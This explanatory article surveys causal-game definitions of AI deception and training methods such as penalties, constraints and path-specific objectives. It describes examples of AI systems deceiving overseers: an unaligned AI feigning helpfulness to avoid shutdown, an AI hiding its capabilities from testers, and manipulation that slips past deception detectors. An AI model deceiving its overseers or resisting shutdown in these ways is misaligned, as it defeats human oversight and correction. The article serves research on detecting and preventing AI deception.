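# Training objectives that penalize formally defined deception, and their limits

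## Why an agent can gain by deceiving, and how causal diagrams show it

Artificial agents trained to maximize a reward sometimes learn to mislead people because doing so increases the reward. In one line of research on this problem, researchers represent the agent, the person it deals with and the reward as variables in a causal model, define exactly which patterns of belief and intention in that model count as deception, and train the agent so that those patterns do not occur. Groups at Imperial College London, the University of Oxford and DeepMind worked out much of the theory between 2021 and 2024. Others have since applied the idea to language models.

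*Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL* (Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a seller who wants a buyer to come to a house showing. The house has a garage and a basement, but it is small, has no backyard and is in a noisy neighbourhood. The buyer knows none of this and decides based on what the seller writes. If training rewards the seller whenever the buyer agrees to come, a seller who calls the house spacious will get more reward with some buyers than one who describes it correctly. This can happen even if nobody intends the deception, because the reward depends on the buyer's decision, the decision depends on what the buyer believes, and the seller's words can change that belief.

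There is some evidence that ordinary training can lead models to deceive when deception is rewarded. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained two small language models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, on the choices of simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. In the sales task, a model wrote two pitches for the same product, twenty simulated shoppers chose between them, and training reinforced the winning pitch. After training with one method, Llama's pitches beat the untrained model's about 56 percent of the time, and the share that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28 to 2.60 percent. Across the three tasks, some kind of harmful content became more common in nine of ten comparisons, even though the models were instructed to stay truthful.

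These figures show a correlation, and sometimes a weak one. With the other training method, Qwen's pitches gained only 0.08 percentage points in the sales task, yet misrepresentation rose from 0.91 to 1.43 percent. To tell whether an agent has a reason to mislead someone, we need to know what its reward depends on and through which causal path.

### Causal influence diagrams

A causal influence diagram maps those routes as a graph with arrows and no loops. Decision nodes, usually drawn as squares, stand for the agent's choices. Utility nodes, usually diamonds, stand for what the agent is trying to maximize, and chance nodes, usually circles, stand for everything else. An arrow means that one variable affects another, unless it points into a decision node. Arrows into decision nodes are called information links, and they show what the agent knows when it chooses.

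*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) applies the diagrams to a recommender, an algorithm that picks posts for a user and earns reward for clicks. The decision is which posts to show. Posts affect clicks directly, because people click on what interests them, and indirectly, by changing the user's opinions. The designers want the algorithm to find posts that suit the user, not to make the user's clicks easier to predict by polarizing them.

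The diagram records only which variables depend on which. A structural causal model, a tool that the computer scientist Judea Pearl developed, adds the functions. Each variable V gets a rule of the form

V = f(parents of V, ε)

where the parents are the variables with arrows into V, and ε is a random input that stands for whatever the model leaves out. All the chance in the model sits in these inputs: give them values, and every other variable has a value too. A decision variable has no function until the agent picks one, and the function it picks is its policy.

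An intervention, written do(X = x), replaces the function for X with the constant x, which cuts every arrow into X. Setting a variable this way is different from observing it. *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (Hammond, Fox and colleagues, 2023) describes a worker, either hard-working or lazy, who decides whether to go to university before applying for a job. Studying is a greater burden for a lazy worker. Seeing a worker at university can therefore be evidence that the worker is hard-working, but not if the worker was forced to go.

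### Instrumental control incentives

With interventions available, Everitt and colleagues can define what it means for an agent to have a reason to influence a variable. Let D be the decision, X the variable and U the agent's total utility. Write U(X_d) for the utility that results if X takes the value it would have had under some decision d, while everything else runs its normal course. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on X if, for every optimal policy,

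E[U(X_d) | what the agent observes] ≠ E[U | what the agent observes].

Informally, if the agent could control X separately from everything else its decision affects, its choice of X would change its utility.

The definition comes with a test that needs no numbers. A diagram with a single decision admits an instrumental control incentive on X if and only if it contains a directed path from the decision, through X, to a utility node. "Admits" means that some choice of functions for the diagram produces the incentive, though the functions that hold in the world may not. Without such a path, no choice of functions can produce it.

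In the recommender's diagram, the user's opinions after reading the posts lie on such a path. The user's initial opinions also affect clicks, but they are off the path because today's posts cannot change them. A variable that the posts affect but that does not affect clicks is also off the path, so any change the algorithm causes in it is a side effect. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method requires someone to know the causal graph already, and that the graph does not measure how strong an incentive is.

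A further limit, which matters more for deception, is that the graphical test shows whether an agent has a reason to influence someone, but not whether that influence is help or exploitation. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) considers a recommender whose user likes either comedy or drama, with equal probability, and watches anything that matches that taste or is addictive. The algorithm knows the user's taste and earns 1 if the user watches, so it can always earn 1 either by matching the taste or by serving addictive content. Both policies are optimal, and both work along the same path, from the content through the user's choice to the reward. Telling help from exploitation requires a definition of deception. One ingredient of that definition is intention, which Ward and colleagues prove has the same graphical test as the instrumental control incentive.

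### When the other party also chooses

In the recommender's diagram, the user is a mechanism that turns posts into clicks. A person who watches the agent and responds to it strategically is better modelled as a second agent. A structural causal game can represent both, because it gives each agent its own decision and utility variables. Under Hammond and colleagues' definition, the game becomes an ordinary structural causal model once every agent has chosen a policy. The agent that may deceive is the signaller, S, and the agent whose decision it influences is the target, T.

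*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) contains the smallest useful example, a "war game" between a signaller and a target. In its five-node graph, the chance node X is the signaller's type, which is strong with probability 0.9 and weak with probability 0.1. An information link runs from X to the signaller's decision Dˢ (defend or retreat), and another runs from Dˢ to the target's decision Dᵀ (attack or not). No arrow runs from X to Dᵀ, so the target sees the signaller's decision but not its type. Arrows run from X, Dˢ and Dᵀ to the signaller's utility Uˢ, and from X and Dᵀ to the target's utility Uᵀ.

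The signaller gets 2 for avoiding attack, plus 1 for defending if strong or retreating if weak. The target gets 1 if it attacks a weak signaller or spares a strong one, and 0 otherwise.

A policy is a best response if no other policy would give the agent higher expected utility, given the other agents' policies. When every agent's policy is a best response to the rest, the policies form a Nash equilibrium. Suppose the signaller is honest, defending when strong and retreating when weak. The target's best response is to attack only when the signaller retreats. A weak signaller then does better to defend, giving up 1 unit of utility to save 2. The target still has no reason to change its policy, since nine in ten defenders are strong. In equilibrium, therefore, the signaller always defends and the target attacks only if it sees a retreat. In one game out of ten, the target spares a weak signaller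 because it behaves as if the signaller were strong.

*A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2022) describes a game with the same structure between an AI system and its human overseer. The AI is equally likely to be aligned with the human's preferences or not. The human sees only whether the AI helps, and then decides whether to shut it down. The AI gets 1 for acting according to its type and loses 1 for acting against it, but it gets 10 for staying on and loses 10 for being shut down. The human gets 1 for the right decision and loses 1 for the wrong one. In equilibrium the AI always helps, whatever its type, and the human never shuts it down. The payoffs below hold the target's response to the signal fixed.

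| Game | Signaller's policy | Signaller's expected utility | Target's expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| War game | Honest | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| War game | Always defend | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Shutdown game | Honest | 1 | 1 |
| Shutdown game | Always help | 10 | 0 |

The graphical test still applies if one holds the target's policy fixed, because Dᵀ then behaves like any other variable on the path Dˢ → Dᵀ → Uˢ. That assumption can fail when the target knows about an intervention before choosing its policy. Hammond and colleagues distinguish such interventions from those that come after agents have chosen their policies. If a publicly known lottery decides who goes to university, a degree stops being a signal and the employer changes its hiring rule, but the rule stays the same if someone secretly forces one worker to go. People may likewise respond differently to an AI system once they know how its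 developers trained it, and an analysis with a fixed target does not capture that change.

### Penalty, constraint or changed objective

Suppose now that a definition of deception is to hand: roughly, that the signaller intentionally causes the target's decision while the target holds a false belief that the signaller does not share. A developer can use it in training as a penalty, so that the agent maximizes

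task reward − λ × measured deception.

Abdulhai and colleagues train the house seller on a reward of this general kind, which combines success at the task with a penalty for deception. The number λ sets the size of the penalty, and the size needed to discourage lying depends on how much the agent gains by it. In the war game, a weak signaller gets 2 by bluffing and 1 by retreating, so any penalty above 1 per bluff makes honesty the better policy. In the shutdown game, an unaligned AI gets 9 by pretending and −9 by being honest, so the penalty has to exceed 18. A developer therefore needs to know what the agent stands to gain in order to know how large to make λ.

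Under a constraint, the agent maximizes its task reward only over policies that pass a deception check. It therefore cannot adopt a deceptive policy that the check catches, however much reward that policy would bring. Sahbane and colleagues enforce the constraint by shielding, in which training starts from a policy known to be safe and replaces it only with one that passes the check.

The remaining design changes the objective so that it no longer rewards the agent for influencing the person. In the war game, Sahbane and colleagues delete the arrow from Dˢ to Dᵀ during training. The signaller can then affect only the payoff of 1 for the action that suits its type, so it learns to defend when strong and retreat when weak, without anyone having to recognize a bluff. *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) introduced the method for cases where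 nobody can specify which beliefs or preferences a person ought to have. The method also removes the agent's incentive to teach people or persuade them honestly.

### Two ways for a penalty to fail

A penalty or constraint on deception leaves in place the path from the agent's decision through the person's decision to the reward, so the agent still has an incentive to influence the person. Training that removes the gain from deception, as formally defined, may therefore shift the agent to other forms of manipulation, which is called substitution.

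Manipulation here means illegitimate influence on a person, whether or not it works through a false belief. It can escape a penalty for two different reasons. The first is detection error, where the definition covers a lie but the measurement misses it. For example, one of the measures that Abdulhai and colleagues use has a language model estimate how far the buyer's beliefs about the five features of the house have moved from the truth. The seller might falsely convince the buyer that the house is large without the estimate registering it. Better measurement helps, and so does a larger penalty, up to a point. If the detector catches only half the bluffs in the war game, the penalty for each bluff it catches has to exceed 2 instead of 1.

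Now suppose the seller describes all five features correctly but gets the buyer to come by exploiting a fear of never finding a home. The buyer believes nothing false about the house, so a perfect detector returns a score of zero, and the penalty stays at zero however much λ is raised. This is a coverage gap, meaning manipulation that the definition does not count as deception.

In real cases, it isn't obvious whether the detector or the definition is at fault when deception is missed. Abdulhai and colleagues concede that their metrics may miss "manipulative framing or strategic ambiguity", and either fault could explain either kind of miss. If a vague answer leaves the buyer believing in a backyard that does not exist, and the scoring model overlooks it, the detector is at fault. If the framing changes the buyer's decision but leaves all five beliefs accurate, the fault is in the definition.

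## Deception defined by behaviour in a causal game

The definition of deception that Sahbane and colleagues check for in their experiments comes from *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, a paper that Francis Rhys Ward, Tom Everitt, Francesca Toni and Francesco Belardinelli published in 2023. In this definition, a signaller S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if:

1. S intentionally causes T's decision,
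2. T believes φ, and φ is false, and
3. S does not believe φ.

Philosophers have long described deception as intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver does not share, and the three conditions closely follow this description. The definition is unusual in how it treats belief and intention. Because it is hard to determine what a neural network believes or wants by looking inside it, the definition relies on how an agent acts and how it would act if the game changed in some specified way.

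A true statement, a silence or a troop movement can meet all three conditions, so deception in this sense does not require a lie. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule, 2026) adopts the definition to classify deception research by risk, and considers it a practical necessity that the definition covers deception without lies. The paper evaluates a game character whose deception was 95.8 percent misdirection rather than fabrication, so fact-checking would have missed most of it. Honest mistakes fall outside the definition. If a language model invents a court case and acts throughout as though the case existed, it believes in the case by the behavioural test, and so it is not deceiving anyone.

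### Belief as a pattern of behaviour

An agent believes φ if it acts as though it had observed φ to be true, and would act differently had it observed φ to be false. To test this, one adds an information link to the diagram so that the agent can see whether φ holds, then compares what it would do in each case with what it does in the original game.

Suppose the house buyer would come to a showing only if the house had a backyard. If he comes, he believes it has one, and since it doesn't, his belief is false. But suppose he doesn't care about backyards and would come either way. Then his decision doesn't show whether he believes there is one, whatever he tells his friends. Starace and colleagues call such a belief unidentifiable from behaviour. A seller who falsely tells this buyer that the house has a backyard has lied to him, but has not deceived him about the backyard under this definition,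 which counts only false beliefs that bear on the target's decision.

Under this test, an agent also cannot believe both φ and its negation, and it cannot hold a false belief about something it directly observes.

### Intention to cause

"The Reasons that Agents Act" (Ward et al., 2024) gives the fullest account of intention in this line of work. Informally, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would serve the agent just as well were that outcome certain to happen anyway.

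In their example, Bob burns down his garage to collect the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. Suppose the payout is worth 10 to him and the garage 4, so that setting the fire leaves him 6 better off than doing nothing. If the insurer were going to pay regardless, he would gain 10 by doing nothing and would not set the fire, so he intends to collect the money. If Alice's car were going to burn regardless, doing nothing would still gain him 0 and he would still set the fire, so destroying the car is a side effect.

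The formal version compares the policy π that the agent follows with some other policy π̂ that it could have followed. A setting is one assignment of values to all the random inputs in the model. The agent intentionally causes the outcome of a variable O in a setting e if there is a set of variables Y that includes O, and a set of settings W that includes e, such that

E[U under π] ≤ E[U under π̂, with Y held, in the settings W, at the values π would give it]

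and no smaller Y or W satisfies the inequality. (In the full definition, each variable in Y has its own set of settings.)

The left side is the utility the agent expects from its actual policy π. The right side is the utility it would expect from the alternative π̂ if Y had the same outcomes as under π. When the right side is at least as large, securing those outcomes is a sufficient reason for choosing π over π̂.

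Y can contain several variables because agents often have several reasons for acting. Alice gives to charity because she wants to help, to look good to her friends and to get the tax deduction, and none of these reasons alone would persuade her to give. She also ends up on the charity's mailing list. The inequality would still hold if the mailing list were added to Y, just as it would if the burnt car were added to Bob's insurance money, but the minimality condition excludes both.

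Minimality over settings similarly excludes lucky outcomes from what an agent intends. Suppose the user of a video recommender sometimes falls asleep with the app running, which counts as watching. The algorithm intends the user to watch when its choice of content affects whether they do, but not when the user is asleep, because then the result would be the same under any policy. Ward and colleagues designed this part to repair a definition that Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner published in 2018, and that Hammond and colleagues adapted to structural causal games. If a sleeping user is the best possible outcome for the algorithm, the 2018 definition implies that the algorithm intends the user to watch only when the user is asleep, even though it cannot influence the result in that case.

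An agent can intentionally cause an outcome of O only if a directed path runs from its decision, through O, to its utility, which is also the graphical test for an instrumental control incentive. Ward and colleagues prove this by contradiction. If no path ran from the decision to O, then O would take the same value under either policy, and holding it fixed would change nothing. The inequality would still hold with O removed from Y, which contradicts the assumption that Y is minimal. The same reasoning applies if no path runs from O to the utility. In Bob's diagram, an arrow runs from the fire to the car, but none runs from the car to anything he cares about.

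As before, a path shows only that intention is possible, but without a path there can be no intention. Deleting paths during training is therefore an attractive safeguard.

### The war game, condition by condition

The 2024 paper defines intention for a single agent making a single decision. The definition can be applied to a game by holding the target's policy fixed, as Sahbane and colleagues do in the war game. In that game, the signaller gets a utility of 2 for avoiding attack and 1 for taking the action that suits its type, and in equilibrium it always defends.

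In the one game in ten where the signaller is weak, the target sees it defend and does not attack. The target would also have held back if it had seen that the signaller was strong, but would have attacked if it had seen that the signaller was weak. By the behavioural test, the target therefore falsely believes that the signaller is strong.

To test for intention, compare always defending with the honest policy, and then give the honest policy the outcome that bluffing brings.

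| Signaller's policy | Target's decision when the signaller is weak | Utility if strong | Utility if weak | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | No attack | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest | Attack | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest | Held at no attack | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

Always defending beats honesty by 0.1. If the target were certain not to attack, honesty would be the better policy, scoring 3.0 against 2.9. The signaller therefore intentionally causes the target to hold back, but only when the signaller is weak. When it is strong, it defends under both policies and the target holds back either way, so the minimality condition excludes that setting.

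The remaining condition is that the signaller does not share the target's belief. Sahbane and colleagues write that the signaller does not believe it is weak, but they must mean strong, because the condition concerns the same proposition that the target believes. The signaller defends whatever its type, so its behaviour does not depend on its type, and by the behavioural test it has no belief about its type. This satisfies the condition, because the definition requires only that S not believe φ, which is true of an agent with no view on φ as well as one that knows φ is false.

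All three conditions hold, so the signaller deceives the target in one game out of ten. The definition applies to a particular policy in a particular setting, which is convenient for training because a program can test the settings one at a time.

### An earlier definition without intention

In 2022, Ward and colleagues defined deception without reference to intention, because they thought attributing beliefs and intentions to machines was contentious and they wanted a definition that would apply to any game. The definition has three layers, all about a Nash equilibrium.

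The definition builds on the influence incentive. An agent has an incentive to influence a variable if some policy that is worse for the agent would have given the variable a different value, after the other players had switched to their best responses. The test for intention above instead holds the target's policy fixed.

The signaller has a signalling incentive about a variable V if it has an incentive to influence the target's decision but would lose that incentive if the target could observe V directly. The influence must therefore work entirely through what the target learns, or fails to learn, about V.

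Finally, the signaller has a deception incentive if it has a signalling incentive and the target decides differently from how it would have decided had it seen V. In the shutdown game, the AI always helps in equilibrium and the human never shuts it down. If the AI helped only when it was aligned, the human would shut it down half the time, so the AI has an incentive to influence the human. If the human could see the AI's type, the AI's behaviour would not affect the human's decision, so this is a signalling incentive. The human would also decide differently, shutting the AI down when it was unaligned, so the AI has a deception incentive.

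Ward and colleagues prove some results that make the definition look sensible. No agent has an incentive to deceive another about a variable that the other observes. Call a signaller's policy truthful if it always leads the target to act as though it had seen V. In a two-player game with a signalling incentive, the signaller has an incentive to deceive exactly when its policy is not truthful. If the signaller affects the target's utility only through the target's decision, the target never does better than under a truthful policy.

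Their other two games show how broad the definition is. SmartVault adapts a thought experiment by the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano. A diamond is in a vault with probability one half. The AI knows whether it is there, and the human has to guess. The AI can say "diamond", say "no diamond", or report the diamond's location in coordinates so precise that the human cannot make sense of them. Training gives the AI a reward of 1 for the coordinates and 0 for either plain answer. So the AI always gives coordinates, and the human learns nothing and does no better than chance.

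The AI has a deception incentive at every equilibrium, even though it gains nothing from the human's confusion. If it had given the plain answer, the human would have guessed correctly, and a human who could see into the vault would not have needed the AI.

The revealing/denying game is about a nuclear command system. An intelligence report states whether another country is about to attack. The AI has not read the report, but it decides whether the human gets it. The human wants to launch if and only if an attack is coming. The AI never wants a launch, and its payoff is 1 if the human doesn't launch and −1 if the human does. Suppose the probability of an attack is 0.3. If the AI reveals the report, the human launches with probability 0.3, and the AI's expected payoff is 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. If the AI withholds it, the human never launches, because an attack is unlikely, and the AI gets 1. The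 AI therefore withholds the report, and has a deception incentive about information it does not have itself. If an attack is more likely than not, the human would launch without the report, so the AI does better to reveal it and the deception incentive disappears.

### What changes when intention is required

Under the later definition, SmartVault no longer counts as deception. The AI's utility depends only on its own report, so no path runs from its decision through the human's guess to its reward, and the theorem on paths rules out intention. The payoffs are consistent with this, because even with the human's guess held fixed, a plain answer still earns the AI 0 instead of 1.

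The human may well have a false belief. If he has to guess and always guesses "diamond", he acts as though he had seen the diamond, and he would have guessed otherwise if he had seen an empty vault. By the behavioural test, he believes that the diamond is in the vault, and half the time he is wrong. The AI leaves him with this false belief, but the definition does not count that as deception.

The nuclear game is a more surprising case of deception, because the AI never sees the report. Ward and colleagues expected a definition based on honesty, meaning accurate reporting of what one believes, to exclude the game for that reason, but the three conditions stated at the beginning of this section do not. Requiring intention excludes side effects, but a signaller can still deceive without knowing the truth. The AI withholds the report to prevent a launch, since revealing it would earn the same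 payoff of 1 if the human were certain to hold back when an attack was coming. The human then acts as though there were no attack, which is false three times in ten. The AI does not itself believe that there is no attack, because it has no belief either way.

| Game | What the signaller does in equilibrium | Deception incentive (2022) | Deception with intention (2023) |
|---|---|---|---|
| War game | Always defends | Yes | Yes, when weak |
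| Shutdown game | Always helps | Yes | Yes, when unaligned |
| SmartVault | Reports unintelligible coordinates | Yes | No |
| Revealing/denying, attack unlikely | Withholds the report | Yes | Yes, when an attack is coming |

Ward and colleagues call the generality of their 2022 definition "both a strength and a weakness". If a system passes a very broad test, its developer has strong assurance that it is not deceptive in any way, but a narrower definition describes more precisely what an agent is doing. Ward and colleagues said they would try to separate intentional deception from deception as a side effect, and the 2023 definition does so. They also warned that honesty is a weaker standard than truthfulness, because a system could remain honest by manipulating its own beliefs.

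A developer who adopts the narrower definition and penalizes only intended deception would leave the SmartVault AI's behaviour unchanged, even with a perfect detector. The fault in that case seems to lie in a reward that ignores whether the human understands the report, and the remedy seems to be to reward intelligible answers. But the developer would first have to notice the problem some other way.

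Hal Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) points out that the law treats results as intended if they were extremely likely to accompany an intended result, even when nobody wanted them. Lawyers call this oblique intent. Someone who has a rotten tooth pulled obliquely intends the pain. Bob would have obliquely intended the destruction of Alice's car, and an AI that foresaw the human's confusion would have obliquely intended the confusion. Ward and colleagues deliberately capture only direct intent, which requires that the agent wanted the result. As a middle course, a definition of deception built on oblique intent could cover the SmartVault case again while still excluding harm that the agent could not have foreseen, but it would require a judgement about what the agent foresaw.

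The survey *AI Deception* (2025) leaves intention out and defines deception by its effects. A signal is deceptive if it systematically produces false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. SmartVault would not count under this definition either, because the AI does not benefit from anything the human does. The receiver's belief counts as false if it conflicts with what the signaller believes, so it need not be false in fact. The survey treats intention-based accounts as useful mainly where goals are explicit or where a model's reasoning shows strategic manipulation.

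### Reading beliefs and intentions off a real system

The utilities in the war game are known, so anyone can check the utility inequality directly, but an observer usually doesn't know what a trained model is maximizing, if anything. Ward and colleagues therefore also define intention purely by behaviour. An observer fixes the outcome, runs the system again, and sees whether it changes its policy. They prove that this test gives the same answer as the utility inequality if the system is optimal under every intervention and changes its policy only when it strictly gains by doing so.

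One example of the test uses CoinRun, a video game in which other researchers had trained agents to collect a coin. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers put the coin directly in front of the agent, it still went on to the end of the level. The agent behaved the same way even when it was guaranteed to get the coin, so getting the coin was not its reason for going to the end.

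Ward and colleagues ran similar tests on the language model GPT-4. Asked whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, GPT-4 told the user to call for emergency help and not to self-treat. When the user added that an ambulance was already on its way, it recommended the aspirin. This suggests that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user to seek help. In another test, GPT-4 translated French instructions for making the explosive C-4, but refused when the user added that he already knew how to make it. The added sentence probably either alerted GPT-4 to what the text was about or shifted the balance between being helpful and being harmless. Taken literally, though, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user to make C-4. With a language model, it is hard to fix an outcome without changing something else in the prompt.

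A more basic difficulty is that both belief and intention depend on what an agent would do in situations that may never have come up. In *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025) ask how well past behaviour can predict what an agent would do in new situations. They describe a medical AI that has learned exactly how two treatments affect patients, then suppose that a second drug fixes every patient's blood pressure. Two models of the world fit all of the AI's observed behaviour, but the first treatment is better for these patients under one model and the second is better under the other. We can't tell from that behaviour which model the AI uses, so we can't predict which treatment it would choose. They also prove that past behaviour can sometimes rule out certain choices, especially when the new situation resembles common ones in the data.

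The same problem motivates *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025), which also takes a pragmatic view of belief. On this view, a system has a belief to the extent that attributing the belief helps predict what the system does. According to the paper, this is hard to apply to language models, where it may be unclear whether a model believes a false statement, is playing a role, or has changed its belief along the way.

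Training has a related limit. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) returns to the problem that SmartVault came from, which is how to train an AI to report what it believes about things its developers cannot observe. The paper proves that no training based only on feedback about behaviour is certain to produce an honest agent, even if the feedback is always correct. An agent could instead learn to give the answers its evaluators would judge to be true, and it would behave differently from an honest agent only when the evaluators were wrong. A deception check that looks only at behaviour during training would face the same difficulty.

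The players may also disagree about which game they are in. Structural causal games normally assume that everyone knows the game's structure, and Hammond and colleagues note that relaxing this assumption would allow for more subjective notions of intent. *Higher-Order Belief in Incomplete Information MAIDs* (Foxabbott, Subramani and Ward, 2025) extends the diagrams to cover such disagreements. In its example, a human tests whether an AI reports its capabilities truthfully. The human can see the capabilities directly, but the AI wrongly thinks that the human cannot see them and will deploy only a weak system. The AI therefore hides what it can do, and the human declines to deploy it. The AI has tried to deceive the human in the ordinary sense. But the human never formed a false belief, so the definition does not count this as deception, and a penalty based on it would be zero.

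### Deceptive output without a deceptive mechanism

The definition can also classify output as non-deceptive when it looks deceptive but nothing in the system was aiming to mislead. *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) describes a hypothetical program that tosses two coins. One determines whether it says it will trade on insider information, and the other whether it says it will admit this to the user. A quarter of the time, the program says that it will trade and will not admit it. Anyone who judged by the transcript alone would call that deceit, but the program fails the causal game's intention condition because fixing the user's response would not change how the coins fall.

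A language model's output also depends partly on chance. The model assigns a probability to each possible continuation, and a sampling rule draws one. A false output therefore doesn't establish that the model gave the falsehood a higher probability than the truth. Shkolnikov tested two open-weight models, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B, because their probabilities can be read before anything is drawn. In one experiment, the models answered yes-or-no questions about an equipment log. Some answers were false even where the model gave the true answer the higher probability. The sampling rule left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen, and about one answer in five was false within those cases.

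A model's reports about its own past are no more reliable. When the models were told to choose secretly among ten options and reply only "DONE", their later answers were spread across all ten. Every run had reached the same internal state before the question, so the models had made no particular choice that a later answer could reveal or conceal. An observer who saw a model's answer change might conclude that it was lying about its secret. When the prompt specified a secret choice, the models assigned about 99.9 percent of their answer probability to it.

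Another of Shkolnikov's experiments comes close to testing for a signalling incentive. In a simulated trading firm, an AI called Alpha trades on a confidential tip, and the models must say, as Alpha, whether they had received non-public information beforehand. The manager, Amy, knows nothing about the source of the trade in one version and already knows about the tip in the other. Ward and colleagues make the same comparison formally when they let the target observe the hidden variable. With no money at stake, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher when Amy did not know about the tip, and Qwen's was 13 points higher.

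That is evidence that the chance of misleading someone affected the models' answers, but the size of the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positively framed questions, and 8 and 1 with negatively framed questions.

The evidence on motive is weaker. Shkolnikov told Alpha to maximize quarterly returns, and varied whether concealing the tip would preserve the gains from the trade or forfeit them. If the models concealed the tip to keep the gains, the instruction should have made them more candid when concealment would forfeit those gains. With positively framed questions, the instruction increased concealment by 12 points in Gemma and 9 in Qwen when concealment preserved the gains, but it also increased concealment by 3 and 4 points when concealment forfeited them. Shkolnikov treats this comparison as exploratory because checks on whether the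 models understood the payoffs fell below the required standard. The result is at least a reason not to infer a model's intention from the goal in its prompt.

Shkolnikov also asks where a deceptive strategy comes from. Telling the models to pass the trade off as the result of public analysis raised the preference for concealment by about 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving them only a goal and circumstances that made concealment useful. Shkolnikov concludes that the experiments do not show that the models have a deceptive objective of their own. The causal-game definition applies regardless, because it treats the signaller's utility as part of the game, whether that utility came from a prompt, training or elsewhere. A model that misleads Amy to protect gains it was told to protect can therefore meet all three conditions.

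## Path-specific objectives: training without reward for influencing the person

Path-specific objectives avoid the need to determine whether a model deceived someone, which is hard because it depends on what the person believed and why the model answered as it did. The developer chooses a part of the world that the model should not exploit, such as a person's beliefs, and trains the model on a reward computed as if its actions had no effect on that part. The model then has no incentive to change those beliefs, whether by lying, flattery or good teaching.

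### Delicate states

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method in 2022 for what they call delicate states, which are hard to write a reward for and easy to exploit deliberately. A person's political views are an example, because there may be no defensible ranking of them for a reward function to follow, and a system that set out to change them could do a lot of damage. The price of an asset can be delicate for a different reason. A designer could easily write a reward for moving the price, but moving it may legally count as market manipulation. The code that calculates an agent's reward is also delicate, because a penalty for tampering with it is no use once the agent has rewritten the code.

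Leaving a delicate state out of the reward doesn't protect it, since a recommender rewarded only for clicks can still increase its reward by changing users' opinions.

Removing the reward for influencing people protects them only if their beliefs are stable, meaning that an agent is unlikely to harm those beliefs when it has no incentive to influence them. Farquhar and colleagues compare a delicate but stable state to a puzzle box, which comes apart if you press the right spots but survives fumbling, or even use as a mallet. They suggest that political views might be fairly stable, since most people can think for themselves even as others pull them in different directions.

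### Counting only some of an action's effects

The method uses Judea Pearl's 2001 definition of the effect an action has along chosen causal paths. One runs the causal model under a default action and records the value of every variable, then runs it again under the action of interest with the same random inputs. In the second run, the change spreads only along the chosen paths, and every other arrow carries the value recorded in the default run. The path-specific effect is the difference in the outcome between the two runs.

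Suppose a recommender shows a user one page of posts today and another tomorrow, and tomorrow's page is already fixed. A page that suits the user gets 6 clicks today and doesn't change the user's opinions. A polarizing page gets 5 clicks today, but a polarized user will click 9 times tomorrow instead of 6. The default is a random page, which gets 3 clicks today and doesn't change the user's opinions either.

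| Today's page | Clicks today | Clicks tomorrow | Ordinary total | Clicks tomorrow with default opinions | Path-specific total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random (default) | 3 | 6 | 9 | 6 | 9 |
| Suited to the user | 6 | 6 | 12 | 6 | 12 |
| Polarizing | 5 | 9 | 14 | 6 | 11 |

Ordinary training favours the polarizing page over the suitable one, by 14 clicks to 12. If tomorrow's clicks are instead calculated using the opinions the user would have had after seeing the random page, the suitable page comes out ahead, by 12 clicks to 11.

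In symbols, the objective for an action a is

U(a, Z_ā),

which is the utility of taking a while the delicate state Z has the value it would have had under the default action ā. Pearl's effect also subtracts the utility of the default action, which is 9 in the example, but subtracting the same number from every option doesn't change which one is best. When an agent acts many times, the calculation has to assume something about its later choices, so it fills in the policy that the agent currently expects to follow.

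The control incentive disappears because Z_ā does not depend on a. The diagram of the objective has no arrow from the action to the delicate state. It must also have no arrows from the rest of the state to the delicate state, since the agent could otherwise influence the user's opinions indirectly, for example by getting the user to spend more time on the site. Once no directed path runs from the action through Z to the utility, the graphical test rules out an instrumental control incentive on Z.

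Those arrows still exist in the real world, so the agent's actions can still change what people think, but the agent gets no credit for the change. It also gets no credit for keeping opinions as they are, which distinguishes the method from penalties on changing the environment. Farquhar and colleagues say the resulting agent does not intend to affect the delicate state, roughly as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner define intention.

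### Three baselines

The designer still has to estimate what the delicate state would have been under the default action. Farquhar and colleagues propose three ways to do it.

| Baseline | Value given to the delicate state | What the designer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Policy | What it would become if a trusted policy were acting instead | A simulation of the whole system |
| State | What a rule predicts from its current value | Knowledge of how it usually changes |
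| Fixed | Its current or initial value | A record of that value, and reason to expect little change |

They consider the policy baseline the most principled and treat the other two as heuristics for when the designer cannot simulate the whole system. Several earlier proposals are special cases of path-specific objectives. For example, Everitt and colleagues suggested scoring a recommender's posts against a frozen model of the user's preferences, which amounts to a fixed baseline.

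Under any baseline, the estimate must not depend on the agent's action or on anything the action affects, because that would restore the incentive. An estimate that meets this condition removes the incentive even if it is inaccurate. With a poor estimate, however, the agent optimizes for users who don't exist, such as ones whose tastes never change.

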